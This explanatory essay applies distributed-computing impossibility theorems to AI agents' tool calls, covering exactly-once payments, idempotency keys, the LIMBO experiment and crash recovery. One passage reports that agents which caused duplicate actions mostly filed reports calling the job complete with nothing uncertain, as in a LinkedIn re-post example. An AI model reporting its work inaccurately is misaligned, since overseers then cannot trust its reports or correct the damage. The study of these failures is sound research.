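# Which agent safety guarantees no increase in model capability can provide

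## How agents depend on messages, and what an impossibility proof shows

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly acts on outside systems through tool calls, with little supervision. Agents charge cards, send email, delete files and deploy software. People who deploy agents without watching them closely want guarantees that a payment goes through exactly once, that the agent stops when told to, and that everyone overseeing it works from the same up-to-date rules.

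Many of these broken promises come from poor judgement. A model misreads an instruction, or retries a payment without checking whether the first attempt worked, and a better model makes such mistakes less often. Other failures come from missing information. These are an old problem in distributed computing, the study of separate machines that cooperate by sending each other messages. Since the 1970s, its theorists have proved that, under stated conditions, no participant can keep some promises in full, however intelligent it is, because the information it needs has not reached it. Anyone relying on a better model to fix a failure therefore needs to know which kind of failure it is.

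### The parts of an agent

In a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, for example to charge $40 to a customer's card. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into a request and sends it over a network to a payment service. The service charges the card, and that change in the outside world is the effect of the call. The service then replies, the harness adds the reply to the model's input, and the model writes its next step. The harness also handles retries, pauses and cancellation. The human overseer's approvals, new rules and orders to stop also reach the agent as messages, and they may never arrive.

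An agent is thus one participant in a distributed system, and networks lose messages, delay them and sometimes deliver them twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) lists what may happen to a request to change something: the service may never carry it out, carry it out before answering, carry it out after the sender has stopped waiting, carry out half of it, or carry it out twice. A request is in flight while it is on its way and has been neither carried out nor answered. Meanwhile, the agent may have only a time-out notice. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) opens with an agent that updates a support ticket but never receives the response, so it has no evidence that the ticket has changed.

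### Promises, failures and delays

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which guarantee that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which guarantee that something good eventually happens. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) illustrates safety with the traffic lights at a junction, of which at most one is ever green, and liveness with an email that eventually either arrives or comes back. For the $40 charge, "no customer pays twice" is a safety property and "the charge goes through" is a liveness property. An agent can easily satisfy the first alone by never charging anyone, and can usually satisfy the second alone by retrying forever. Charging the customer exactly once is harder because it requires both.

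Liveness is also weaker than it sounds, because it guarantees that something will eventually happen but sets no deadline. Aspnes remarks that one could wait decades for an email that must eventually arrive without the property being violated. An overseer who orders an agent to stop rarely means that it may stop eventually. The useful guarantee is that the agent causes no effects after the order, which is a safety property.

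Participants can also fail in different ways. In a crash failure, a machine stops. In an omission failure, messages are lost in transit. In a Byzantine failure, a participant may do anything, including what an attacker would choose. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (Lynch, 2025) gives the example of a participant that sends conflicting information to the others, and traces the research to a problem about aircraft altimeters, one of which might be faulty. A harness that stops halfway through a job has crashed. A model that invents a tool result, or obeys instructions an attacker planted in a web page, is Byzantine to the other participants. Better models make such behaviour rarer, which is valuable, but most of the impossibility theorems still apply because they require nothing worse than a lost message or one crash. The FLP theorem, on agreement among several participants, requires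 only that one participant may stop.

Systems also differ in their timing guarantees. In a synchronous system, every message and every step finishes within a known limit, so participants can proceed in rounds. In an asynchronous system, messages arrive after some unknown delay, and no participant can rely on a limit. Partial synchrony, which Lynch studied with Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer in a 1988 paper, lies between the two. Either a limit exists but nobody knows its value, or a known limit holds only from some unknown moment on. Participants can infer a failure from silence only when there is a limit. If every answer must arrive within two seconds, a participant still waiting after three knows that something failed, but without a limit the answer may just be late.

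A thirty-second time-out limits only how long the harness waits for a request, which may itself take any amount of time. The time-out can therefore give the false impression that the agent works under a limit on how long requests can take. Li notes that few services document a maximum.

### Two runs that look the same

A run is one complete course of events. Two runs are indistinguishable to a participant at a given moment if its local state, meaning everything it has received and done so far, is the same in both. *Silence* (2018) writes this as r_i(m) = r′_i(m), where r_i(m) is the local state of participant *i* at time *m* in run *r*, and r′_i(m) is the same for run *r′*.

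Suppose the agent sends the $40 charge and gets a time-out. It may be in any of these runs, among others.

| Run | At the payment service | What reaches the agent | The list of charges, read at once | Right next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost request | The request never arrives | A time-out | Empty | Send again |
| Lost reply | The service charges the card; the network drops the reply | A time-out | One charge | Do nothing |
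| Late request | The service charges the card forty minutes later | A time-out | Empty | Do nothing |

If the service offers no list of charges to read, an agent that gets no reply to a charge request has the same evidence whether the request or the reply was lost. Resending is right if the request was lost, but it charges the customer twice if the reply was lost. The agent will do the same thing in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

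Suppose now that the agent can read the list. If only the reply was lost, the list will show the charge, and an agent that checks before retrying will handle the case correctly. Better models can help here. But a late request looks exactly like a lost one, and Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this problem if the service does not recognise repeats. Any policy that gets the charge through within some time *T* when the original request has vanished must at some point send the request again. Now suppose the original is merely slow and takes effect later than *T* plus whatever lag the list has. Until the agent re-sends, every reading matches what it would have seen if the request had vanished. It therefore re-sends here as well, and the customer pays twice. An agent that checks for a day before retrying will still fail on a request that takes two days.

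Longer proofs join many such pairs into a chain. In the chain Aspnes describes, each run looks the same as the next to at least one participant. If all participants must reach a common decision, the participant that notices no change makes the same decision in both runs, and the others have to match it. The decision is therefore the same in every run of the chain, even though the first run calls for one answer and the last calls for the opposite. The Two Generals result, about two parties who must coordinate over a connection that loses messages, has a proof of this form.

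### Why a cleverer participant does no better

None of this depends on how the agent chooses its actions, because a policy is a function from observations to actions, and a function returns the same output when given the same input. This is true whether the agent is a ten-line script, a frontier model or a team of experts.

Aspnes notes that the standard formal model lets each participant compute any mathematical function, in effect by using a gigantic lookup table. A participant could therefore solve the halting problem (deciding for any program whether it will ever finish, which no computer can do in general) between receiving a message and answering it. The impossibility proofs would still apply to that participant. Lynch likewise ignores the resources used by local computation, treating them as insignificant compared with those used by interaction. Both attribute the field's many impossibility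 results to the fact that no participant can see the state of the whole system. Proving that a problem is hard for one machine is notoriously difficult because a mathematician has to rule out every algorithm that anyone might devise. When several machines each see only part of the system, the proof can rely on what they do not see.

Attiya and Ellen (2014), in *Indistinguishability*, describe a participant's state as what it knows about the system, and an unsolvability proof as showing that the participant cannot learn what it needs to know. *Silence* gives an exact definition of knowledge, in which a participant knows a fact if the fact holds in every run that the participant cannot distinguish from the actual one. By that definition, an agent with only a time-out to go on does not know that its request failed, even if it confidently reports a failure.

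Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions, but this randomness does not remove the problem. In a deterministic protocol, an agent takes the same actions in any two runs that look the same to it. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) extends the method to randomized protocols, where identical observations give each action the same probability. Suppose an agent sees only a time-out and re-sends the request with probability *p*. If the request was lost, the charge fails to go through with probability 1 − *p*, and if the reply was lost, the customer pays twice with probability *p*. These two failure rates add up to 1 for any *p*, so at least one of them is a half or more.

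A capable model can do better than a coin toss by estimating which run it is in. If 99 of every 100 time-outs at some service are lost requests, an agent that has learned this will re-send after each time-out, which is right in 99 cases and charges the customer twice in the other. A better model may also find a second place to look up the charge, or pick a safer tool before it sends anything. In ordinary use, these gains may matter more than any theorem. The theorems apply to the uncertainty that remains after the agent has checked every available source.

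### What the proofs leave open

Aspnes qualifies the claim that a task is impossible in a footnote: "Without making additional assumptions, always a caveat when discussing impossibility." The results also concern only guarantees. They prove that a bad run exists but don't show how often one occurs, which for a well-run service might be once in a million calls.

So every workable remedy either changes an assumption or settles for a weaker guarantee. Suppose the payment service promises that no request will take effect more than two minutes after the agent sends it. The agent can then wait two minutes, plus the time the list takes to update, check the list once, and act correctly in all three runs. This delays every call whose outcome is in doubt, and leads to a double charge if the promise is ever broken.

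The service could instead keep a record of requests. The agent attaches an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeat and carry out the request at most once. The agent still cannot tell the runs apart, but it no longer needs to, because sending the request again with the same key is harmless in every run. Someone must build and maintain that record, and it must be kept at the service, because the effect happens there. Alternatively, the operator can allow the agent to stop, report that it cannot determine the outcome, and pass the matter to a person. This prevents a double charge but no longer guarantees that the charge goes through.

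Lynch gives an example from her own research in which a small change in the requirement makes an impossible problem solvable. In an asynchronous network with one faulty participant, no protocol can guarantee that the participants will eventually agree exactly, but they can agree approximately, on numbers that lie close together. Lynch also reproduces a prize citation by Jennifer Welch and Nir Shavit, who credit FLP with leading designers to clarify the circumstances in which their systems work. A vendor who promises exactly-once payments is relying on some assumption, and such a theorem is probably most useful to a buyer of agents as a reason to ask what that assumption is.

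### Would two-way links remove the limit?

Borrill (2026), in *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong*, accepts the theorems as valid mathematics but disputes what they are about. Borrill argues that they describe systems built from one-way messages, which may or may not arrive. On this account, engineers chose to build systems this way, and physics did not require it, since electromagnetic interaction runs both ways and a receiving antenna also radiates. Borrill, whose colleagues at DÆDÆLUS work on a network design called Open Atomic Ethernet, would replace the message with a two-way transaction that completes for both ends or for neither. No message would then be in flight, neither end could move on without the other, and the proofs would not apply. Borrill compares the message in flight to the ether of pre-relativistic physics, an entity that no experiment can detect.

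Borrill is right that the theorems are conditional. The difficulty is in building the new transaction out of links that can fail.

Two-way traffic alone does not help, because the standard proof already allows it. In Aspnes's version of the Two Generals argument, both sides may send in every round. The same reasoning applies inside the proposed transaction. Suppose the last signal of a successful exchange travels from end B to end A. B receives nothing after it, so B observes the same thing, and completes, whether the signal arrives or the link fails first. If A needs that signal to complete, a link failure leaves B complete and A not. If A does not need it, the exchange still succeeds without it, and the same argument applies to the signal before it. Repeating this shows that either some failure leaves one end complete and the other not, or both ends "complete" without having exchanged anything.

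*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part V* (Borrill, 2026) gives two answers to what happens to an unfinished exchange. If the confirming signal does not arrive within a set time, the exchange aborts and the state returns to the last checkpoint. During a partition, when some parts of a system cannot reach others, the transaction stays "tentative" until the link recovers or another path is found. Both are familiar trade-offs. Aborting after a set time is safe only if each end can be sure what the other has done by then, which is an assumption about timing. Leaving a transaction tentative indefinitely gives up liveness. Borrill grants that physics guarantees partitions, and proposes linking machines in triangles so that two machines can communicate through a third if their direct link fails. That should make the bad run rarer, but all the paths can still fail together.

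The comparison with the ether also fails, because a charge in transit can be detected when it arrives and appears on a bank statement. Borrill's best example of an indivisible two-way operation is a swap of values between two memory locations. This works inside one computer, where common hardware can order the operations, but two machines in different buildings share no such hardware. Aspnes notes that any interaction between physically separated processors has to transmit information from one place to another, so all distributed systems pass messages at a low enough level.

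The design may still be good. It connects neighbouring machines with circuit-board traces or cables under half a metre long, and split outcomes could become very rare at that range. But an agent's payment request crosses the public internet and several companies' systems before it takes effect.

### Theorems and borrowed names

Under the CAP theorem, a service must choose during a network partition between keeping its data consistent and answering every request. The theorem is so well known that its name is also used for claims of a different kind. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026) proposes that when a prompt does not determine a unique answer, a model cannot be strictly correct, strictly unbiased and decisively useful all at once. In one example, a model must choose between two students for a scholarship. Student A has higher grades and student B has greater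 financial need, but the prompt does not specify which should count for more.

The observation is sensible, and Venugopal calls it a conjecture, but its formal argument follows directly from the definitions. When nothing in the prompt justifies a preference, a decisive answer must still name A or B, while a strictly unbiased answer must name neither. This contradiction doesn't depend on language models, lost messages or failed links. The user can resolve it by stating a criterion, and the model can avoid it by giving a conditional answer. Readers of a new "CAP for AI" can ask which messages may fail to arrive, and which two runs look the same to which participant. If these questions have no answer, the result may still be worth reading, but impossibility proofs from distributed computing don't support it.

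Other analogies are useful because they make predictions. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents to networks of computers because, in both, each member works from its own local context, communicates by messages, works at the same time as the others, and can fail. The comparison implies that Amdahl's law applies to teams of agents. The law caps the speed-up from adding workers at 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *p* is the share of the work that can run in parallel and *s* is the number of workers. With 90 per cent parallel work and five workers, the cap is about 3.6. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this by giving teams of one to five agents sets of twenty programming subtasks. Highly parallel work gained most from extra agents, and work with long chains of dependencies gained almost nothing. Even on the highly parallel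 work, the overall speed-up was significantly below the cap, though the shortfall was not significant for one of the three models tested.

The same researchers list where the comparison fails. Agents talk in natural language, which is ambiguous, and their failures involve meaning and probability, whereas the classical theory often assumes well-defined faults. Those differences weaken predictions about how teams behave. The argument about the timed-out payment still holds, because it doesn't require the agent to resemble a server, only to act on what has reached it over a network that can lose or delay messages.

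## A payment whose reply is lost: making an action happen exactly once

Exactly-once execution combines two guarantees, which engineers call at-most-once and at-least-once. An agent provides the first if it never re-sends a timed-out $40 charge, and the second if it re-sends the charge until the payment service acknowledges it.

When the reply to a payment is lost, the model could avoid charging twice by checking whether the charge went through before retrying. Alternatively, the harness could manage retries for the model, or the payment service could recognise repeated requests. Li built LIMBO, a simulated office with a hidden record of everything that happens in it, to find out which of these safeguards matters.

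### The LIMBO experiment

LIMBO contains six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. An agent receives an ordinary job, such as announcing a software release on two social platforms, opening a ticket and emailing a summary. The last instruction is to make every action happen exactly once.

A service's contract, meaning the rules it offers its users, determines whether a request can carry an idempotency key and how soon a new item appears in the service's lists. Of the eleven kinds of request that create something new each time, only card charges and posts on one social platform accept a key. The email service's Sent folder can lag by two minutes, and another social platform has no list of posts.

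In most episodes (single attempts at one job), Li makes a chosen request go wrong in one of twelve ways. Four of them look like a plain time-out. The service may never execute the request, execute it and lose the reply, execute it 90 seconds after the agent sent it, or execute it after a random delay of 40 seconds to two hours. Two more produce a general server error, which may or may not hide a completed action. In another, an operation on a batch of database rows stops halfway. In the eighth, the network delivers a request twice while the agent sees an ordinary success. With the other four, such as a "try again later" response from an overloaded service, the agent can be certain that nothing happened.

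The agent can read the services' lists, wait on a simulated clock, or ask a simulated operator, who can see what happened and answers after fifteen minutes. It finishes by filing a report, which can list any actions it is unsure about. Software then compares the outcome with the hidden ledger of effects. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it.

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five providers, all available in September 2026. Most episodes used a minimal harness, and the rest used three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The models could not tell whether a timed-out request had taken effect. In pairs of episodes that differed only in this respect, the agent's first move was the same 87 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for two runs of the same episode.

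### Why checking before a retry is not enough

An agent that re-sends lost requests will also re-send slow ones, because the two look the same until the slow one arrives. Li's Proposition 1 states this as an exact condition for requests that carry no key and create a new effect each time the service executes them.

Let *t*₀ be the time when the request times out, and let λ be the lag of the service's list, so that a reading at time *t* shows only effects from before *t* − λ. Suppose a policy always completes the job by *t*₀ + *T* if the original request is lost. It can do this only by re-sending the request. If the original is merely late and takes effect at *t*₀ + δ, no reading before *t*₀ + δ + λ can show it. So whenever δ > *T* + λ, the policy re-sends before it can see any difference between a lost request and a late one, and both copies take effect.

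If an agent always finishes within an hour and uses a list of charges that lags by two minutes, it will duplicate any charge that lands more than 62 minutes after the time-out.

### Why a key is enough

Li's Proposition 2 covers a service that recognises repeated requests. The agent attaches an idempotency key to its first request. If no acknowledgement arrives, it repeats the request with the same key until it receives one. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the outcome of the original. If a batch stopped halfway, the repeat resumes where it stopped.

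Every copy of the request then carries the same key, including a slow original, a duplicate made by the network and all the agent's retries, so at most one copy can have an effect. The agent stops retrying only when it receives an acknowledgement, which the service sends only after executing the request, so at least one copy, and therefore exactly one, has an effect.

The proof assumes that some request and its reply eventually get through. If the connection never recovers, the customer still cannot pay twice, but the charge may never happen.

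### What better models fix

When the service had executed a request but the reply was lost, the six frontier models in LIMBO duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of episodes. Two weaker models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, did so in 18 per cent. After a misleading server error, the rates were 8 per cent for the frontier models and 47 per cent for the weaker two. In these cases a read-back (checking the service's list) reveals the completed action, and the stronger models nearly always did one before retrying.

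The same frontier models caused duplicates in 56 per cent of episodes when the request was still in flight, and in 74 per cent when the network delivered it twice. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 posted a release announcement on LinkedIn and got a time-out. It checked the recent posts, posted again, and reported the job as complete. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the model sent it.

All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before re-sending a late request still duplicated it. Nearly all of them waited for the list's documented lag to pass, counting from the error. But the lag starts when the request takes effect, and the agents could not know when that would be.

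Li also estimated how much of the explainable variation in duplicates came from each factor. For faults that a read-back resolves, the choice of model accounted for 53 per cent and the contract for 30 per cent. For late and twice-delivered requests, the contract accounted for 81 per cent and the choice of model for 8 per cent.

Capability still had some effect on late requests. GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25 per cent of them, while the other frontier models duplicated 46 to 72 per cent. When Astra met the same LinkedIn time-out as Claude, it asked the operator instead of posting again, and the announcement appeared once. This is consistent with Proposition 1, because the operator had information that the agent lacked. Agents that never re-sent a late request had a duplicate in 1 per cent of 84 episodes. A better model can recognise that it doesn't know whether a request succeeded, but it then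 depends on someone else to complete the task.

When a request is delivered twice, the agent sees a success, so it has no reason to check or ask. All eight models with complete results scored 74 or 75 per cent.

A list that cannot show late effects can make duplicates more likely. Frontier models duplicated 28 per cent of unprotected requests when the service had an up-to-date list, 31 per cent when the list lagged, and 13 per cent when there was no list. They tended to trust a list when there was one, whereas without one they asked the operator in 87 per cent of the episodes where the action had taken effect.

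In 90 per cent of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate, the agent's final report said the job was completed, and in 80 per cent it also listed nothing as uncertain. The agent could hardly have reported otherwise when a request was delivered twice. After a time-out and a retry, though, it could have reported that a duplicate was possible, so part of the failure is poor judgement that training might correct.

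Duplicates also became more common when Li removed the sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. They rose from 12 to 22 per cent on faults that a read-back resolves, mostly among the weaker models, and from 58 to 71 per cent on late requests. Real instructions rarely include such a sentence, so LIMBO's main figures probably understate how often duplicates happen in practice.

### What keys change

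Li then changed the services so that every request that creates something new could carry a key, and kept the models and tasks the same. The agents attached keys in 98 per cent of episodes without special instructions. Their overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The rate fell from 61 to 9 per cent for late requests and from 74 to 7 per cent for requests delivered twice.

The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. In 432 cases an agent re-sent a late request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had carried no key, and 68 per cent of these produced a duplicate. In two cases an agent invented a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

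These are failures of judgement, and the choice of model affects how often they occur. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models one decision after a time-out, with the correct key in the prompt. Some versions also included a second key that would not protect the request. GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when the second key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the correct key every time under both labels. Li suggests a remedy that does not need a better model, in which the harness fixes one key for each intended action and overwrites whatever key the model supplies on a retry.

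### Other tests of uncertain outcomes

Li's results help to reconcile three other studies from 2026 that point to different remedies. In *Did It Happen?*, Shengyao Sun gave five models pairs of identical time-outs across 81 software-engineering templates. The action had completed in one of each pair and failed in the other. Li reports that the models retried blindly about half the time unless Sun offered them a status query or a stable key. That suggests giving models a way to check whether an action happened. But no action in Sun's pairs is still in progress, so a truthful status query always gives the answer.

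Sanjana Gopnal Swamy's IdempotencyBench counts duplicate effects under several retry schemes. Swamy argues that exactly-once behaviour depends on the software that executes the actions and that prompting cannot supply it. This fits the LIMBO results for late requests but not for lost replies, where the model made most of the difference. Swamy's reported results come from scripted agents, so they could not show any benefit from a model that checks first. Swamy also observes that keys protect only when they stay the same across retries, and the "-retry1" cases show that this holds for real models.

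*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper in the harness that looks for the intended result after an ambiguous error and retries only if it finds none. The experiments covered 300 runs of one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut duplicates from 72 to 20 per cent on one task and from 76 to 20 per cent on the other. The baseline was weak because its prompt told the model to retry without checking. Li rebuilt the wrapper in LIMBO, where it made no improvement for Claude Opus 5.5, which already checks before it retries, and raised MAI-Code's rate of exactly-once success from 59 to 62 per cent. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that, without keys, retries can still produce duplicates.

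### Retries and guards in the harness

A harness can also make matters worse. Many software libraries retry failed requests automatically, before the model sees any error and can check whether the first request went through. When Li added this behaviour to LIMBO, exactly-once success fell from 72 to 50 per cent, because every lost reply led to a duplicate.

Li's guard is a layer of fewer than 200 lines of code between the model and the services. It attaches keys where services accept them. It checks before repeating a request that may already have succeeded, and checks again once the list's lag has passed. It does not repeat an action it cannot verify, and it tells the model when an outcome is uncertain. With the original contracts, the guard raised MAI-Code's exactly-once success from 59 to 76 per cent but left Claude Opus 5.5 at 77 per cent.

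For GPT-6 Sol, the guard raised duplicates on late requests from 50 to 71 per cent. According to its messages, the guard would verify before any identical retry, and the model asked the operator less often, in 3 per cent of episodes instead of 12. Asking was a sound precaution, and the model largely replaced it with the guard's check, which did not work because it could not detect requests in flight either.

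To find the highest success rate a guard could achieve, Li tested an unrealistic one that had access to the hidden ledger and every request in flight. It blocked any retry of a request that was going to land, but success still reached only 87 per cent. Almost all the remaining duplicates were requests without keys that the network had delivered twice. No model or harness could do better in LIMBO without a change to the services. When the ordinary guard attached a key to every request, success reached 99 per cent. Li also found that, with keys available everywhere, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no duplicates in any of the three production harnesses or the minimal one, even without the guard.

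### What waiting can buy

An agent that knows the longest time a request can stay in flight can wait that long before checking whether the request took effect. When every late request in LIMBO landed after exactly 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds achieved 99 per cent exactly-once success, compared with 43 per cent for one that waited 60 seconds.

Li's random delays are harder. They are log-uniform between 40 seconds and two hours, which means that the logarithm of the delay is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The share of late requests still to land *W* seconds after the agent sent them is

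(ln 7200 − ln *W*) / (ln 7200 − ln 40) = ln(7200/*W*) / ln(180).

After ten minutes, the share of late requests not yet caught is ln(12)/ln(180), or about 48 per cent. After an hour it is ln(2)/ln(180), or about 13 per cent. Each doubling of the wait catches another 13 per cent of all the late requests, so each extra minute catches fewer than the one before. Bringing the share down to 1 per cent takes an hour and 54 minutes.

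| Wait before checking and retrying | Late requests still to land, by the formula | Exactly-once success in LIMBO | Average simulated time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 92% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 61% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 40% | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| 1 hour | 13% | 84% | 49.9 minutes |

The delays Li drew differ somewhat from the formula, and 18 per cent of them exceeded an hour. Some episodes succeeded even after a short wait because the agent never re-sent the request. With the guard and keys on every request, 94 per cent of episodes succeeded under the same delays, at an average of 1.5 minutes per episode.

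These figures count only late requests, which may be a small share of all time-outs. Suppose that when a read-back does not immediately explain a time-out, the request has vanished nine times in ten and is late one time in ten. If the agent waits ten minutes and the list is still empty, a retry will cause a duplicate about 5 per cent of the time. After an hour, the risk is about 1.5 per cent. For a low-stakes action, this risk may be acceptable. In LIMBO, waiting two hours would remove the risk, but only because Li's distribution ends at two hours.

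### The choices and their prices

According to Liu and colleagues, a retry is justified only if an enforced key protects it or the evidence shows that the original request has not taken effect and no longer can. An empty list that may be out of date satisfies neither condition. When neither holds, the operator has to accept a weaker guarantee or find more information.

| Choice | What it guarantees | Price |
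|---|---|---|
| Send once and never retry | At most once, unless the network delivers the request twice | The action may never happen |
| Retry without a key until acknowledged | At least once, if the connection recovers | The action may happen several times |
| Retry with the same key | Exactly once, if the service enforces the key and the connection recovers | The service must build and keep a record of keys |
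| Wait out a known time limit, then check | Exactly once, if the limit holds and the network makes no copies | Each doubtful action takes as long as the limit |
| Ask a human | Exactly once, if that person can find out what happened | Staff time, and a job that stalls until the answer comes |

Where no key is available, the right choice depends on which error would do more harm. A second appointment reminder is a small nuisance, so retrying is reasonable, but a second transfer of a house deposit is serious enough to justify stopping and calling the bank. Asking someone helps only if that person has better information than the agent. LIMBO's operator always answers truthfully from the ledger, but a support worker who reads the same out-of-date list as the agent can only repeat its mistake. *Exactly-Once Is a Fantasy*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends recording "unknown" as a separate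 outcome, so that nobody later mistakes it for a failure and retries.

### What a key requires of the service

A key prevents duplicates only if the service checks it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on twelve workflows in which the service completed an action but the acknowledgement was lost. Retrying without keys produced duplicates in 53 per cent of trials. Adding keys to every request reduced this only to 45 per cent, because just three of the twelve services tracked them. Those three had no duplicates. At five services with no protection, every trial ended in a duplicate, with or without a key.

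The service must also check the key and reserve it in a single step. Suppose it checks only whether a completed charge exists under the key. The original request passes the check and then stalls. The retry passes the same check, because nothing has completed yet, and charges the card. The original then resumes and charges it again. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) built this race into a simulated service and showed that a retry with the correct key can still produce two effects. Amazon Web Services recommends a conditional write, which creates a database record only if none exists for that key, so that two simultaneous retries cannot both succeed.

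If the service reserves the key but crashes before making the charge, a later retry may find the key taken even though no charge was made. The safest design puts the key and the payment in one database transaction, which saves both or neither. This is possible when the payment is itself an entry in the same database, such as a transfer between two accounts at one bank.

Services also delete old keys. The payment company Stripe may remove them once they are 24 hours old, according to its *Idempotent requests*, and then treats a request with the same key as new. Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours, and Plane may delete them after 30 days. Suppose a charge times out at six on Friday evening and a colleague restarts the job 63 hours later, at nine on Monday morning. A retry with the original key could charge the customer again at Stripe or Lead Bank. By then the list will almost certainly show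 whether Friday's charge went through, so an agent returning to an old job should read the list first.

Deletion also brings back the need for a time limit. If a retry succeeds and a copy of the original request arrives after the service has deleted the key, the service will execute that copy too. Proposition 2 assumes that the service never deletes a key. A service that keeps keys for 24 hours assumes instead that no request stays in flight longer than that. This is far safer than assuming that no request outlasts the few minutes an impatient agent might wait, but it isn't guaranteed.

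The key must identify the intended action, which is difficult. Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. If an agent repeats the call in the next block and the wrapper recomputes the key, the retry gets a new key and is no longer protected against duplication. If a customer intends to make two identical purchases in the same block, they share a key and count as one. It is safer to create the key when the agent or the user decides on the action, and to store it with the exact text of the request where a crash cannot erase them. The text matters because a language model may reword an email when it tries again, and some services, such as Stripe, reject a repeated key if the contents of the request have changed.

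### Where keys stop helping

Many services rely on another system to make the final change. An email service can accept a key, record it and refuse repeats, but it must then pass the message to the recipient's mail server. If the connection drops before that server confirms receipt, the email service cannot tell whether the message arrived, which is the same problem the agent had after its time-out. Mail servers normally try again, so the recipient may get two copies of a message that the agent sent once, with a valid key.

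Lecture slides from UT Austin state that no transaction covers both a program and an outside service, so a crash between an effect and its record can leave either one without the other. The slides recommend giving each effect an identity that anyone can search for later. Their example is a program that posts a build report as a comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The program hides a label in the comment that names the exact version of the code. After a crash, it searches for the label and posts only if it finds none.

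This handles a crash after the comment has appeared, but not a crash while the comment is still in transit, because the search would come back empty and Proposition 1 would apply. The label still lets the program repair the damage later by finding two comments with the same label and deleting one. But nobody can recall an email that has reached another company, and the sender cannot force that company's server to discard repeats.

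A key's guarantee therefore extends only to the last system that both checks the key and makes the change. Beyond that, the sender must choose between at most once and at least once, and can sometimes make duplicates harmless. For example, two copies of an invoice with the same number are unlikely to lead to two payments if the customer's accounts department checks the number.

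## A job that crashes half-way: restarting without repeating or losing work

In LIMBO, an agent waiting for a reply at least had a record of its request. In real deployments, the process that runs the agent can stop, for example when a server restarts or runs out of memory. A job that waits two days for someone's approval may well outlast the process that started it. The harness then starts a new process, which has only what the old one saved to disk and what the new one can look up elsewhere.

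The operator wants the new process to continue where the old one stopped, without repeating or skipping anything. Suppose the job includes a $40 charge and the harness keeps a record of finished steps. The payment service makes the charge, while the harness writes the record to its own disk. One has to happen before the other, and the process can crash in between.

| Order of work | Moment of the crash | Record after the restart | Charges made | Result of trusting the record |
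|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record, then charge | Between the two | "Charged" | None | The customer never pays |
| Charge, then record | Between the two | No entry | One | The customer pays twice |
| Record the intention, charge, record completion | Just before the charge | "About to charge" | None | Outcome in doubt |
| Record the intention, charge, record completion | Just after the charge | "About to charge" | One | Outcome in doubt |

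Recording the intention first is the best of these options because the record at least shows which step is in doubt. But the cases in the last two rows leave the same record on disk, so the new process is in the same position as an agent that has only a time-out to go on. No model can determine from that record alone which case occurred.

### The crash theorem

Lampson (1993) argues in *Reliable Messages and Connection Establishment* that a receiver must save something each time it accepts a message, or else it will sometimes deliver a message twice or lose one. When a message reaches a receiver that has just restarted, the receiver must work out whether it has already delivered that message. It cannot tell if delivery changed nothing that survives a crash.

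*The impossibility of implementing reliable communication in the face of crashes* (Fekete, Lynch and colleagues, 1993) proves a stronger result. An earlier version, *The Data Link Layer* (Lynch, Mansour and Fekete, 1988), sets out the exact assumptions. A sender and a receiver exchange packets over two links, one in each direction. The links may lose packets, but they keep the rest in order and never copy or invent any. If either side keeps sending, some packets eventually get through. Nothing limits how long a packet or a step may take. A crash returns that side's program to a fixed starting state, erasing its memory. The program handles every message in the same way, whatever its contents.

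No pair of programs can meet all three of the theorem's requirements, even though messages are allowed to arrive in any order. The programs must never deliver a message twice, never deliver one that nobody sent, and eventually deliver every message that the sender accepts after its last crash, provided the link then stays up.

The proof starts from an uneventful run in which the sender transmits one message, the receiver delivers it, and nothing crashes. A station that restarts and then receives the same packets as in this run can repeat its part of the run, sending the same packets again. The proof uses this to fill a link with old replies:

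1. The sender starts the exchange, and the receiver replies. The sender crashes before reading the replies, which are still on the link.
2. The restarted sender takes the old replies for answers to its own packets, so it gets further through the exchange and sends more packets.
3. The receiver crashes, restarts and works through this longer series, which produces a longer series of replies. Alternating crashes continue until the link to the sender holds every reply from the uneventful run, including the final acknowledgement.
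4. The sender crashes for the last time and accepts a new message. It reads the old replies and concludes that the message has arrived, while the link loses every packet it sends.

Both stations are now in the same states as at the end of the uneventful run, apart from the contents of the messages, but the new message has not arrived. If the programs do nothing more, that message is lost. If they go on to deliver something, they can also do so after the uneventful run, where the only message had already arrived, and they would then deliver a repeat or a message that nobody sent.

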